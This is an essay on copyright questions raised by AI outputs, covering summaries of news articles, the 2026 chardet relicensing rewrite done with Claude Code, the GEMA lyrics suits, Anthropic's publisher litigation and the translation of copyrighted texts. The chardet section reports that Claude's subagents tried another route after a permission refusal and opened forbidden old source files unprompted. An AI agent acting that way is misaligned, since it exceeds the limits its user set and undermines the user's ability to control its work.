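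The remaining question is **whether the reader still needs the original**, and the legal sense of "substitute" differs here from the everyday one. Courts weigh lost readers only once an output has taken protected expression. Many readers of the bulleted list will never open the newspaper's article, because they wanted to know why the bridge fell and now they do. The newspaper has lost those readers but has no copyright claim, however much the investigation cost, because copyright doesn't protect facts. The Supreme Court confirmed this in *Feist v. Rural Telephone* (1991), when it refused to reward a telephone company for the labour of compiling its directory. A plot summary may borrow more of what the author invented, yet hardly anyone who wanted to read the novel will settle for it.

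The defendants' argument that anyone may use facts and outlines is therefore correct within limits, and it protects most of the summaries people ask for. It weakens as an outline includes more invented incidents, and it does not cover borrowed phrasing or arrangement. News publishers have good reason to worry about both the lists and the paraphrases, but copyright gives them a remedy only for the paraphrases.

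### What an assistant can observe

Many of the facts that decided these cases emerged only in litigation. When an assistant receives a request, it has no information about whether a market for licensed abridgments exists or whether the user's firm is about to cancel its Westlaw subscription. The assistant can identify whether the text came from the user, a web page it has just fetched or its own training. It can also usually distinguish a novel from a news report, which matters because the same level of detail is riskier in fiction.

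The wording of a request can also show whether the user wants information about a text or a replacement for it. Someone who asks "What happens in chapter nine?" or "what did the inspector do wrong?" wants information. Someone who asks for a rewrite that "covers everything in the same order" wants a replacement, as does someone who asks for a chapter-by-chapter version "so I don't have to buy the book", although a user can ask for that without knowing it raises any issue. A user may also disclose a competing use outright, for example by asking for a rival publisher's case notes to be reworded for a database they are building, much as Ross's drafters would have had to do.

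When the source is in the conversation, the assistant can also compare its own draft with it before answering, to see whether the draft follows the source paragraph by paragraph and whether it keeps all the memorable details. If the draft is too close, the assistant should usually write a better summary rather than refuse. For the Millbrook article, that means reporting the collapse, the reused photograph and the inspector's name, and linking to the newspaper for the rest.

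## The chardet rewrite: replacing a library's code to change its licence

A rewritten program can replace the original more completely than a reworded article can, because most users never read the code and care only about what it does. In March 2026 this led to a public dispute over chardet, a small library (a package of code that other programs use) for the Python programming language. Chardet guesses which character encoding produced a string of bytes, so that a program can display Russian or Japanese text instead of gibberish. It has more than 130 million downloads a month.

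Mark Pilgrim wrote chardet in 2006 by porting Mozilla's C++ detector to Python, and released it under the GNU Lesser General Public License (LGPL). The LGPL is a copyleft licence, which means anyone may use, change and share the code, but whoever distributes a modified version must offer it on the same terms. The permissive MIT licence lets people do almost anything with the code, including building closed products from it, provided they keep the copyright notice. Copyleft depends on copyright, so if a new program neither copies the old one nor derives from it, the old licence does not apply.

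Pilgrim left the public internet in 2011, and Dan Blanchard has maintained chardet since 2012. In 2015 Python's developers considered adding it to the standard library, the packages that come with every installation, but its licence, the LGPL, prevented this. Blanchard complained in 2021 that "we don't really have a way to relicense it", as Corbet (2026) reports in *The relicensing of chardet* for the Linux news site LWN.

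### Five days with Claude Code

In February 2026 Blanchard tried replacing all the code instead. He used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which reads and writes files, runs programs and hands parts of a job to subagents (further instances of the model). The work took five days. Chardet's *Changelog* (2026) announced version 7.0.0 on 2 March as a "ground-up, MIT-licensed rewrite" with the same package name and interface (the functions that other programs call), so existing software could switch to it without changes. Version 7.0.0 was also 41 times as fast as version 6.0.0.

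Two days later Pilgrim reappeared and opened a complaint titled "No right to relicense this project" on the project's GitHub page. *Can coding agents relicense open source through a "clean room" implementation* (Willison, 2026) reproduces much of the exchange. Pilgrim wrote that the maintainers had "ample exposure to the originally licensed code", so this was not a clean-room rewrite, and that using "a fancy code generator" gave them no additional rights. Blanchard admitted the exposure but replied that clean-room work is "a means to an end, not the end itself", and that he could show by measurement that the new code was independent of the old.

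### What a clean room proves

In a clean room, one team studies the old program and writes a specification of what it does. A second team, which has never seen the old code, writes a new program from the specification. Compaq used this method in 1982 to clone the IBM PC's BIOS, the built-in software that starts the machine. *Re: LLM based rewrites*, a message to Linux kernel developers, adds that someone must certify that the second team never saw the old code, and that all communication between the teams must be auditable.

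No statute requires a clean room. Companies use one to prepare evidence in case someone sues. It removes the access that claimants rely on to prove copying, so any remaining similarity probably comes from the task itself. Companies have won without one. In *Sony v. Connectix* (2000), Connectix repeatedly copied Sony's PlayStation BIOS while developing an emulator, and a federal appeals court still found fair use because the finished product contained none of Sony's code. A clean room can also fail if the specification describes the old program's structure so closely that the second team unknowingly rebuilds it.

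Pilgrim was therefore right that Blanchard had no clean room. Blanchard did not need one, as he argued, but without it he had to rely on a comparison of the two programs and a record of how he had made the new one.

### What Claude read

The record is unusually full because Blanchard later published the session transcripts with a long commentary. He had told Claude to use no LGPL or GPL source code, not to look at the existing chardet and to start from an empty repository. He approved only version-control commands in advance, so most other actions needed his permission. On the first day, a subagent tried to list the old repository's files, and when he refused, it tried another way. He blocked that too and moved the new project to a folder well away from the old one.

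Claude still read several of the old files:

| Date | Old file | Who prompted it | What Claude took from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 February | `charsets.py` | Blanchard | Which encodings belong to which era |
| 25 February | `create_language_model.py`, `languages.py` | Blanchard | Links between encodings and languages; character substitutions |
| 26 February | `__init__.py` | Claude, when Blanchard asked for a comparison with old versions | Names and types of parameters |
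| 27 February | `universaldetector.py`, `__init__.py` | Subagents, unprompted | A confidence threshold, a table of encoding names, default behaviour |

Blanchard's first reply to Pilgrim described an empty repository "with no access to the old source tree". That was wrong, and Willison soon found a reference to `charsets.py` in the published plan for the rewrite. The later commentary is much more candid, but its opening summary attributes the exposure to old code to subagents that ignored instructions. Blanchard had asked for several of the files himself, though he has a good defence for those requests because he had written nearly all of the files' contents.

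Claude's use of `universaldetector.py` is harder to dismiss. All 567 lines of the file, which includes design that goes back to Mozilla, were in Claude's context (the text the model works from at a given moment) while it was writing new code. Blanchard replies that the detection engine had been complete for two days and that Claude needed the file only to keep some old parameters working, which is a strong point. He also cites git blame, a tool that shows who last changed each line, which lists him for 510 of the 567. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because someone who edits every line of another author's function is listed as the last editor of all of it, even though the result is still a modified version of that function.

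### What Claude remembered

Claude had also learned chardet in training, so it could draw on the library from memory even when nobody opened a file. Blanchard tested this by asking Claude to describe chardet without using tools. Claude described in detail how the old code tracked valid byte sequences and used character frequencies to break ties. But it got the class hierarchy wrong, left out at least three of the old detectors, and made up names for states that are only numbered in the real code. Blanchard concluded that Claude understood the architecture thoroughly but could not reliably reproduce the source code.

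On 12 March yannleretaille (2026), in *2026-03-12 Opus 4.6*, put similar questions to Claude Opus 4.6, again without tools, and asked for code excerpts. This time the model produced long stretches of plausible chardet code. They included two of the three detectors missing from Blanchard's test and the confidence threshold of 0.20, which Blanchard's subagents had looked up on 27 February. A model's recall evidently varies with the prompt, so one failed attempt to extract code is weak evidence that the model cannot produce it. Blanchard accepts that telling a model to avoid LGPL code reduces the risk of reproduction without eliminating it.

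### What the similarity figures measure

Blanchard's main evidence comes from JPlag, a tool that teachers use to catch students who copy programming assignments. JPlag throws away variable names and layout, turns each program into a sequence of tokens that stand for its constructs, and looks for runs of tokens that two programs share. Here are three invented ways to count the bytes above 127 in a file:

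```python
# A
for b in data:
    if b > 127:
        high += 1

# B
for x in buf:
    if x > 127:
        n += 1

# C
n = sum(x > 127 for x in buf)
```

In a longer program written this way, JPlag would match A with B, since only the names differ. It would probably miss C, even if a programmer had written C by condensing A.

Between versions 6.0.0 and 7.0.0, JPlag found an average similarity of 0.04 per cent and a maximum of 1.30 per cent. Most earlier releases had scored between 80 and 99 per cent against the release before. The average is almost useless here because version 6.0.0 has about 293,000 lines, most of them generated tables, while version 7.0.0 has about 4,000. Even if Blanchard had copied all of version 7.0.0 from version 6.0.0, the average would have been only about 3 per cent. Version 6.0.0 itself averaged only 3.3 per cent against version 5.2.0, although the detection code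 had carried over unchanged.

The maximum is more informative because it measures how much of the smaller program matches. It was 80 per cent for the previous release, so 1.30 per cent is very low. The matches total 47 tokens in three places: import statements, the set-up of a command-line tool, and a chance resemblance between a list of language codes and a row of variable settings.

A second tool, Copydetect, compares the programs file by file. Its highest score, 59 per cent, was for a three-line start-up file that almost any Python package has. It also found a 10 per cent overlap between the old and new versions of the main detector class. That overlap included a table of equivalent encodings that was in none of JPlag's three matches, so a low JPlag score is weak evidence that no data was copied. Neither tool's scores cover the new version's statistical models, which are in binary files.

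Neither tool can rule out that Claude reworked the old design in a new form. Corbet gives the example of translating chardet into Lisp, a very different programming language. The similarity score would be low, but most people would agree that the Lisp version derived from the original. Chardet itself began as a port of Mozilla's C++ code, which is why it was under the LGPL, even though Pilgrim's Python had little text in common with the C++.

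### Interface, tests, algorithms and code

To decide whether the rewrite kept the original design, one has to compare the programs layer by layer, as the court did in *Altai*, and set aside what copyright does not protect.

Blanchard kept the interface so that existing software would still work. Much of it is removed at the filtration step because compatibility requires it. Even if some of it is protected, *Google v. Oracle* (2021) would help him. In that case, the Supreme Court held that Google made fair use of about 11,500 lines of declarations it had copied from the Java interface, without deciding whether copyright covered them.

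The tests are a large collection of files whose encodings are already known. They specify the correct answer for each file, but not how the old code reached it. Other people may have rights in the files. Debian, which distributes its own package of chardet, records that the project collected them over the years from random places, mostly with no detailed copyright information. Redistributing the files therefore calls for care, but their unclear ownership gives Pilgrim no claim over the new detector.

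Copyright does not protect algorithms, though it can protect the particular way a programmer organises them. The old chardet ran dozens of detectors side by side. Each one passed the bytes through its own state machine and kept a running confidence score, and chardet chose the result with the highest score. Version 7.0.0 has a single sequence of 12 stages, each of which either returns an answer or shortens the list of candidates. The old code scored text by sorting pairs of characters into four classes of likelihood, while the new code compares byte pairs with a table of 256 by 256 weights. The ideas the two versions still share, such as ruling out impossible encodings first and ranking the rest by frequency, also appear in detectors from Google, IBM and Mozilla's newer browser code. The IBM detector is weaker evidence than the others that programmers reach these ideas independently, because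 it drew on the same Mozilla research paper as chardet.

Blanchard argues that the shared data are facts. This is right for the character substitutions, which follow from the encoding standards. Sorting encodings into eras takes judgment, but Blanchard made those judgments himself, so they aren't a problem for him. The parts most open to doubt are the name table and default settings that the subagents took from `universaldetector.py`. They are small, and old programs rely on them.

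Blanchard has the better copyright argument on this evidence. Richard Fontana, who co-wrote the current LGPL, saw no basis for requiring version 7.0.0 to use that licence, because nobody, including Pilgrim, had identified any protected material from earlier versions in it. Meeker (2026), an open source lawyer, calls this "probably the right legal analysis" in *The Chardet Controversy*.

### Objections that survive a low score

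Pilgrim's strongest argument is about how the new code was written. Blanchard had worked on the old code for more than a decade, Claude could describe its design from memory, and Claude's subagents had opened the central file. Blanchard then published the result as the next version of the same program. A novelist who worked this way would struggle to show that the new book was independent. But these facts prove only access, which Blanchard does not deny, and Pilgrim would still have to show what the new version copied from the old one.

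The Free Software Foundation, which publishes the LGPL, objects to calling any such process clean. Its executive director, Zoë Kooyman, told *The Register* that there is nothing clean about a model that "has ingested the code it is being asked to reimplement" (*AI can rewrite open source code*, 2026). This is a good answer to Meeker, who suggests that an AI can act as a neutral party between whoever writes the specification and whoever needs the new code. A model that can reproduce the old program's constants is not neutral in that sense, although a model that was not trained on the program might be.

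Others object that the new licence protects users less. Hong (2026), in *Is legal the same as legitimate*, accepts most of the legal argument for AI rewrites but rejects a popular comparison with the GNU project, whose programmers rewrote the tools of the Unix operating system. They replaced proprietary software with free software, whereas Blanchard removed the guarantee that other people's improved versions of chardet would stay open. Hong is right about this difference, but the loss is limited, because anyone can still use and change chardet 7.

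The programmer Armin Ronacher had wanted chardet under a different licence for years and admits to being biased. In *AI And The Ship of Theseus*, Ronacher (2026) argues that if you throw away all the code and start again, "it's a new ship", even if it behaves like the old one. Copyleft has always relied on rewriting being slow and expensive, and Ronacher welcomes the change. Ronacher is wrong that Claude worked only from the interface and the tests, but the main argument doesn't depend on this.

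Many critics would have accepted the rewrite under another name. ShiftMag's *License Laundering and the Death of Clean Room* argues that chardet's value lies in the trust attached to its name. Trademark law governs names, and Meeker thinks Blanchard may effectively control this one after so many years. Blanchard kept the name so that millions of users would get the faster version automatically, but this also exposed them to the legal uncertainty. A company whose software updates its dependencies each night could have begun shipping code with a disputed licence before anyone there had heard of the dispute.

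### Removing the author's name and licence

US law has a separate rule about the notices attached to code, which can apply even where the code does not infringe. Section 1202 of the copyright statute, which Congress added in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, forbids intentionally removing or altering "copyright management information". The term covers the title, the names of the author and owner, and the terms of use, including an open source licence. The person must also know, or have reason to know, that doing so will help or conceal infringement. Damages run from $2,500 to $25,000 for each violation. In *Beyond Infringement*, a student note in the *Stanford Law Review*, Bersh (2026) points out that the claimant need not show that the material is copyrightable, and that courts disagree about whether fair use is a defence.

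Copying one of Pilgrim's files and deleting the licence at the top is an easy case. A rewritten file is harder because the new text never had a notice to delete. The claimant has to argue that the new file is a copy of the old one with its notice missing, and US courts are split on whether such a copy must be identical to the original. In *Doe v. GitHub*, a suit by programmers over Copilot, a coding assistant trained on public code, the trial court held that the copy must be identical. The federal appeals court for the western states agreed to decide the question and heard argument on 11 February 2026.

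Bersh wants courts to allow section 1202 claims over AI outputs only when the output is an identical copy, because a looser rule could cost developers billions of dollars over otherwise lawful outputs. The choice of rule hardly matters for chardet, since its new code probably wouldn't meet the looser standard either. It matters more when a user pastes in an LGPL file and asks for the same code with new variable names and no header. Under the strict rule, those few changes would defeat the section 1202 claim, which is an odd result for a law against removing copyright notices. The user could still be liable for ordinary infringement.

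### After the release

The new code is still called chardet and has not returned to the LGPL. On 24 March Blanchard replaced the MIT licence with 0BSD, which does not require attribution, for every release since 7.0.0. Fontana had asked whether the MIT licence made sense for code that was almost entirely AI-generated, since US law gives no copyright to work without a human author. The change of licence has no bearing on Pilgrim's complaint. In *chardet 7.7.0*, the page for the 18 October release, Blanchard (2026) maintains that no version since the rewrite derives from the original. The page credits Pilgrim as chardet's creator, and Blanchard has restored Pilgrim's lost early work to the project's public history.

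Beasley (2026), who packages chardet for the Fedora version of Linux, told its legal mailing list in March that Fedora could stay on version 6.0.0 for quite a while. Bradley Kuhn of the Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that enforces copyleft licences, posted as bkuhn that he was leading an analysis of the case and that it would take a long time. Meanwhile, he advised anyone using chardet commercially to call a lawyer.

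Other developers have used AI to rebuild much larger programs. Eordano (2026), in *AI Clones and the Explosion of Libre Software*, reports that one engineer at Cloudflare produced a replacement for Next.js, a popular framework for building websites, in a week. The chief executive of Vercel, which makes Next.js, called the replacement intellectually dishonest. Ronacher observes that Vercel had itself used AI to rebuild bash, a standard command-line program with a copyleft licence.

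People who rebuild a commercial game's source code from the finished program often aim for code that compiles into exactly the same instructions, whereas Blanchard tried to avoid similarity. The game's artwork, music and characters also have their own protection. An office program that imitates only the commands and behaviour of a commercial one is closer to chardet. In *Lotus v. Borland* (1995), a federal appeals court held that copyright did not protect the menu commands of a spreadsheet program. Copying a program's icons or help text could still infringe.

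A case from November 2026 fits the everyday meaning of laundering better than chardet does. Asahi Linux, a project that brings Linux to Apple's newer computers, moved from the MIT licence to the GPL, a stronger copyleft licence than the LGPL. *Проект Asahi Linux меняет лицензию с MIT на GPL* (2026), a Russian news article, reports that makers of commercial clones had taken unfinished code from the developers' personal repositories, and that some published derivative versions without credit or used AI tools to rewrite the code and hide its origin. The article adds that the MIT licence permits this. That is not quite right, because anyone who distributes a substantial portion of MIT code must keep its copyright notice. The GPL will give Asahi a stronger claim against people who copy its code into closed products, but it will help less against a thorough rewrite, for the reasons that made Pilgrim's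 claim difficult.

### What a coding assistant could have done

Claude had no good reason to refuse Blanchard's request. He was the maintainer, he stated his aim openly, and he wanted a faster and more accurate program as well as a new licence. An assistant could still usefully ask who else owns rights in the old code, and whether the new version has to keep the old name. It should also disclose that it has probably trained on the library, so the result will not be a clean-room rewrite regardless of its instructions. Many users, unlike Blanchard, would not know this.

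Claude could also have handled the ban on old code better. Blanchard's request for `charsets.py` conflicted with his own rule, and Claude could have asked whether he meant to make an exception. The subagents needed the rule as well. Blanchard quotes the prompt for one of them as "Research chardet 6.x compat params", which contains no reminder to avoid the source. That subagent could have learned most of what it needed by reading the published documentation and by running the old version and checking its output, as Claude did in other sessions. If Claude had kept a list of the files it opened, Blanchard would have avoided his inaccurate first reply to Pilgrim.

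If a user instead pastes in Asahi's code and asks for a version that nobody could trace, the assistant should not help to hide the source. The user may well be entitled to adapt older code that Asahi released under the MIT licence, so the assistant can offer to do that and keep the notice at the top of the file.

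## Song lyrics: altered words, translations and who is answerable

Lyrics are short and appear on many fan sites, so a language model may be able to reproduce most of a song, but only fragments of a typical novel. It may also get some of the lyrics wrong. In November 2025 a court in Munich had to decide whether lyrics that ChatGPT had partly made up still infringed copyright, and whether OpenAI or the user had copied them.

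### Nine German songs

GEMA, which collects royalties in Germany for composers, lyricists and music publishers, sued two OpenAI companies over the lyrics of nine songs, including Herbert Grönemeyer's "Männer" and Reinhard Mey's "Über den Wolken". OpenAI did not dispute that the lyrics were in its training data. The judgment, LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), records that GEMA's lawyers asked ChatGPT, in German, "What are the lyrics of" a given song, or asked for the chorus and then for the first and second verses. ChatGPT produced the lyrics without searching the web, so all nine came from its training.

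For five of the songs, ChatGPT returned so much of the text that the judges had no doubt. For the other four, it got a passage right and invented the rest. It gave the 25-word chorus of "36 Grad" correctly but made up a first verse when the lawyers asked for it. With "Es schneit", a children's song about snow, it invented the verses but repeated the real chorus three times, spelling one word three different ways.

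The judges asked whether creative elements of each lyric were still recognisable in the output. They took this test partly from an adviser's opinion in the furniture case that the CJEU decided about three weeks later. For the four garbled songs, they first checked that the surviving passage was original enough to be protected by itself. Fifteen words from "Männer" passed because of their repeated opening and the contrast between toughness and secret weeping. Once a passage passed, the invented lines around it made no difference.

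An invented chorus shows how this works:

> I leave the porch light burning for the moths.
> They've had a better year of it than me.
> You told me you were going to park the car.
> That was in March. How hard can parking be?

Suppose that an assistant half remembers it:

> I leave the porch light burning for the moths
> that dance around like memories of you.
> You told me you were going to park the car,
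> and now the rain is all I'm talking to.

Two of the four lines are intact. The line about the car is an ordinary sentence without its joke, and a court might not protect it on its own. The line about the moths is more likely to be protected. If it is, the assistant has copied it, and adding two bad lines is no defence. The judgment gives less guidance on a lyric that a model has reworded entirely, because some of the original wording survived in all nine songs.

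GEMA also complained that ChatGPT had credited songwriters with lines they never wrote. According to the law firm MME (2026), the judges dismissed this claim because they did not think the errors harmed the writers' professional standing seriously enough. A garbled lyric still infringes copyright, and it also misinforms the user.

### Who made the copy

The judges rejected OpenAI's argument that whoever typed the prompt was responsible. German law treats the person who controls an act of copying as the one who commits it, and the judges held that this was OpenAI because it had chosen the training data, designed the model and run the service. The prompts were simple and supplied none of the content, and merely asking a question that set off the process did not make the user the copier. The judges added that control might pass to a user who "provokes" an output, but they did not need to decide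 what would count as provoking one.

The court probably called the prompts simple a little too readily. Some of the questions went to custom versions of ChatGPT that GEMA's lawyers had set up as experts in song lyrics, with a note that the expert knew every lyric and could reproduce it correctly and completely. That note encourages a model to recite lyrics, but it does not supply the words, which was the court's main point.

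The finding also meant that OpenAI could not use Germany's exception for private copying. Only natural persons can rely on it, and the judges had just held that the copier was a company. They distinguished the case from online radio recorders, where the customer counts as the maker of the recording and can use the exception.

OpenAI filed an appeal in early December 2025. The case tracker *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* still listed the appeal as pending before Munich's higher regional court in September 2026. The appeal judges may ask the CJEU for guidance, since the definition of a reproduction is a matter of EU law.

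GEMA's second case, against Suno, an American service that generates songs from written instructions, concerned prompts that contained part of the work. GEMA's staff pasted in the original words of six songs, including "Forever Young" and "Mambo No. 5", and added only the title and a general style such as "Latino Pop". Suno produced recordings with recognisably the original music and argued that GEMA's prompts had caused this. LG München I (2026) disagreed in its judgment of 31 July, because the prompts had left the melody, harmony and rhythm open and the model had supplied them. Suno also could not use the EU rule that shields services which store other people's material, since the recordings were its own output.

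To get these results, GEMA entered the same prompt 176 times for one song and 124 times for another, then chose the clearest copy. The judges accepted that the same prompt would not always produce an infringing song, but replied that Suno had 2.2 million visitors in a month, so even one copy in 176 attempts would reach many people. GEMA's tests establish that infringement happens, but they are a poor estimate of how often ordinary users encounter it. The law firm CMS notes that the judgment is not yet final.

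In both cases the company was liable for what its model had reproduced from memory. Neither court had to rule on text that a user pastes in and gets back in another form. On the same reasoning, the case for treating the user as the copier is much stronger there, because the user supplied all the protected expression and the system only reworded it. OpenAI or Anthropic could still be liable for helping.

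### The publishers' suits against Anthropic

The main American case about lyrics began in October 2023, when Concord, Universal and ABKCO sued Anthropic over more than 500 songs. Some of the publishers' examples were direct requests for lyrics, but they also reported that Claude produced lines from Don McLean's "American Pie" when they asked for a song about the death of Buddy Holly. A user who made that request would have wanted a new song and might never have known that it contained McLean's lines.

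The publishers asked for an order that would restrain Anthropic until trial. In January 2025 the two sides settled the part of this request about outputs, and Judge Eumi Lee approved their agreement. Anthropic already had guardrails, which are filters and other measures that stop Claude from giving out lyrics. It agreed to keep them on its existing models and to apply guardrails consistent with them to new models and products. It may change the guardrails as long as they do not become materially less effective. If the publishers find that the guardrails are failing, they can notify Anthropic, which must investigate and say in writing how it will fix the problem or that it will not.

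The agreement lasts only as long as the lawsuit, and Anthropic admitted nothing by signing it. The publishers can complain about outputs that reproduce their lyrics in whole or in part, or that are derivative works based on them, which would include translations. TorrentFreak pointed out that the agreement did not affect the dispute over training.

In March 2025, Lee refused to block the training. The publishers had argued that Anthropic was damaging their market for licences. Lee replied that they were asking the court to define a market for AI training while "the threshold question of fair use remains unsettled" (Brittain, 2025, for Reuters). A day later, Lee dismissed the claims that Anthropic was liable for its users' infringements. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Anthropic scores dismissal of secondary liability, DMCA CMI claims of Concord Music* (2025) reports that the complaint had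 not identified specific infringements by anyone other than Anthropic. The publishers amended it, and in October 2025 Lee let those claims go ahead.

Both sides have since asked Lee to decide the case without a trial. The publishers want a ruling that Anthropic infringed, and Anthropic wants one that it did not, or that its use was fair. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Concord Music Group v. Anthropic I* listed the hearing for 21 October 2026. Anthropic calls its use of lyrics "transformative" because, as PYMNTS quotes the company, it used them to "help Claude understand human language". This is a serious defence of training, but a much weaker defence of Claude reciting a song in a conversation, because the user then gets the lyrics for the same purpose that a licensed lyrics site serves.

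The same publishers filed a second suit in January 2026 over Anthropic's alleged use of pirated copies of more than 20,000 songs. Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell brought their own suit in 2026, so all three of the largest music publishers have now sued Anthropic.

### Direct and secondary liability after *Cox*

American law separates the direct infringer, who does the copying, from those who help or profit. When a service responds automatically to customers, several appeals courts treat the company as a direct infringer only if it also took some deliberate act. In *Cartoon Network v. CSC Holdings* (2008), the appeals court in New York held that when a cable customer told a remote recorder to save a programme, the customer, not the cable company, made the copy.

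Secondary liability depends on someone else's direct infringement and has two main forms. A company is vicariously liable if it has the right and ability to control the infringement and profits directly from it. Contributory liability applies to companies that help an infringer. Until 2026, many courts held that a company could be contributorily liable if it knew about particular infringements and kept supplying a service that contributed substantially to them.

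The Supreme Court ended that in March 2026, in *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment*. Record companies and music publishers had sent Cox, an internet provider, many notices about customers who shared pirated songs, and a jury awarded them $1 billion because Cox had not cut off enough of these customers. An appeals court threw out the damages but agreed that Cox was contributorily liable. The Supreme Court unanimously ruled for Cox. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that a provider is liable only if it intended people to use its service to infringe. A claimant can prove this in two ways, by showing that the provider induced infringement or that it tailored the service to infringement, so that the service has no substantial lawful use. Knowing that some customers infringe is not enough. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox was not liable but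 thought the majority had narrowed the law more than the case required.

The decision badly weakens the contributory claim against Anthropic. Judge Lee let that claim proceed in October 2025 because the publishers had plausibly alleged "the requisite knowledge", as quoted in *Judge Lee rejects Anthropic’s motion to dismiss parts of Concord Music’s complaint* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2025). Knowledge is no longer enough. Because a general assistant has lawful uses, the publishers would have to show that Anthropic encouraged people to use Claude for infringing lyrics, and its guardrails suggest that it did not.

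*Cox* did not change vicarious liability. The publishers allege that Anthropic is paid every time someone requests their lyrics through its API, which businesses use to build on Claude and pay for by the amount of text. This ties payment to infringement more closely than Cox's flat monthly fee, which the appeals court had found insufficient. It isn't conclusive, because Anthropic charges the same for a lawful output of the same length.

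Direct liability is now the more important question. Cox only carried data between its customers and other people, whereas Claude composes the text that the user receives. The publishers can argue, much as the Munich judges did, that the company whose model supplied the words made the copy. Anthropic can cite *Cartoon Network* and answer that the user made it, because the user chose the song and submitted the request. The comparison with *Cartoon Network* is much stronger for text that the user pastes in than for a lyric that Claude recalls. It seems weak for a recalled lyric because the cable customer recorded a programme that the company was already broadcasting under licence.

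The user can also be liable. Under American law, someone who asks for a lyric may directly infringe copyright unless fair use applies, and someone who posts it online is responsible for publishing it, wherever the words came from. Claimants still tend to sue the company, because it has more money and can change what the model does for everybody.

### Private translation in four countries

If countries enforced the author's right over translation literally, a tourist could not use a phone to translate a short poem. Countries avoid this result in different ways.

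German law allows anyone to make a translation and requires the author's consent only to publish or exploit it. The Munich judges followed earlier decisions and treated any written-down adaptation as a reproduction too, so a private translator may also need the private copying exception. The exception covers a few copies for personal use, unless the source was obviously unlawful, but it does not cover copying essentially a whole book except by hand.

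In Britain the exceptions for private study and non-commercial research cover translation, as long as the use is fair. Private study excludes study for a commercial purpose, direct or indirect. Someone else may do the copying for the student, but not if that person has reason to believe that several people will receive substantially the same material at about the same time and for the same purpose. The exception therefore fits translating a verse that one student has pasted in much better than it fits a service that gives the same translated hit to thousands of people.

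Japan has the clearest rule. Its statute lets people copy works for use at home or in a similarly small circle, and another article lets them translate, arrange or adapt works for the same purpose.

In the United States, the fair use argument that helps a student practising French may not help the company whose assistant translates the lyrics. In *Princeton University Press v. Michigan Document Services* (1996), a federal appeals court refused to let a commercial copy shop rely on the educational purposes of the students who bought its course packs. A publisher would cite that case against an AI company. The company would reply that the shop sold many copies of the same excerpts, while an assistant translates one passage for one person who already has it.

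### A verse, a remembered song and a novel

Suppose a Spanish speaker hears the song about the moths, copies the chorus from a licensed lyrics site and asks an assistant what it means. The assistant should translate all four lines: "Dejo encendida la luz del porche para las polillas. Les ha ido mejor este año que a mí ..." It could add that the last line is a joke about having been left, since a learner may take the question about parking literally. The user already has the English text, so the translation does not replace the need to obtain it, and few people would buy a licensed Spanish chorus just to follow a song on the radio.

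The same goes for most of what people paste in. A woman who finds her grandmother's letters in Polish probably does not own the copyright, which belongs to the writers and passes to their heirs, but an assistant should translate them without first raising this. Browsers have offered to translate whole web pages for years, so an assistant that refused to translate a pasted Korean news article would be less useful than a browser.

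A request for "the lyrics of that song in Spanish", with no text, calls for a different answer, because the assistant would have to recall the protected words and supply a complete adaptation of them. On the reasoning in the Munich case, the company would be the copier and could not rely on the user's private purpose. A filter that looks for matching words would miss the copying because the output is in another language. The assistant can still explain the song. It might write, "The singer keeps a light on for someone who said they were going to park the car and has been gone since March. The singer pretends to believe that parking is the reason for the delay." It can also offer to translate any lines that the user pastes in.

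Licensed lyrics sites pay publishers, so asking the user to paste the lyrics from one preserves a payment that would be lost if the assistant recited the song. It also means the assistant translates the real song, whereas GEMA's lawyers often got verses that did not exist. Some users will find the request pointless because they can find the text in seconds, and they are right that it is less convenient.

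At the other extreme, a user uploads a novel by a living author and asks for a complete Portuguese version to sell. The output would be a near-equivalent for every reader of Portuguese, and none of the exceptions above would apply. If the user has no permission, the assistant should decline. It could help them find and write to whoever owns the Portuguese rights.

Many people who upload a novel wrote it. Others have a licence or are translating a work whose copyright has expired. An assistant usually can't verify any of this, and demanding proof from everybody would mostly obstruct authors. If the request leaves real doubt, the assistant need only ask once whether the user has the translation rights. It should also check which text it is translating. Anyone may translate *Anna Karenina* from Tolstoy's Russian, but a recent English translation has its own copyright, so a Portuguese edition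 based on it needs permission from the English translator or publisher.

The hardest request falls between these and comes from a reader who wants to read a Hungarian novel that nobody has published in English, and pastes it in chapter by chapter. German law's bar on copying nearly whole books and the third fair use factor may both count against helping. But the reader bought the book, will not share the translation and has no English edition to buy instead. Helping seems to me morally right and legally defensible, though the argument is weaker if a licensed translation is on sale or the reader plans to post the chapters for other fans.

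### Licensed machine translation

That argument may also weaken as authorised translations become cheaper. In November 2025 Amazon launched Kindle Translate, which lets authors who use its self-publishing service machine-translate their own books, at first between English and Spanish and from German into English. Amazon labels the translations for buyers. The Dutch publisher Veen Bosch & Keuning had announced a trial of machine translation a year earlier, limited to commercial fiction whose authors agreed.

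Literary translators have objected to these schemes because of the quality of the translations and the threat to their work. For copyright, the important feature is that the author, who owns the translation right, has consented, even though the software may be much the same as a pirate's and the translation may be no better. These services also make it harder to argue that an unauthorised translation harms nobody because no publisher would have paid for one. A book that was never worth a human translator's fee may now be worth translating by machine, and the author can reasonably expect to be the one who sells that translation.

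### What regulators ask of providers

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a set of voluntary commitments that companies can use to show they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused. Its copyright chapter requires signatories to use appropriate and proportionate technical safeguards to prevent their models from reproducing protected training content in an infringing way. Signatories must also prohibit infringing uses in their terms or, for open-source models, warn against them in the documentation. Both duties apply whether the company runs the model in its own product or supplies it to another business.

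The technical duty covers only material that a model recalls from its training content. For a novel that a user uploads to translate into Portuguese and sell, the code calls for only a rule in the terms of use. This division is sensible because a company can test whether its model reproduces song lyrics, but it cannot tell from an uploaded file who owns the translation rights.

The US Copyright Office described several kinds of guardrails in a report on AI training, released in a pre-publication version in May 2025. They include filters that block requests likely to produce protected material, filters that check the output, training methods that make copying less likely, and hidden instructions to the model. The Office treated guardrails as evidence about fair use and did not say that the law requires them. It concluded that copying whole works for training should count less heavily against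 a developer if effective limits stop the model from giving protected material back to users. It also warned that when users can easily get close copies of protected works from a model, the copies "can substitute for sales of those works", a passage that the Munich judges quoted against Suno.

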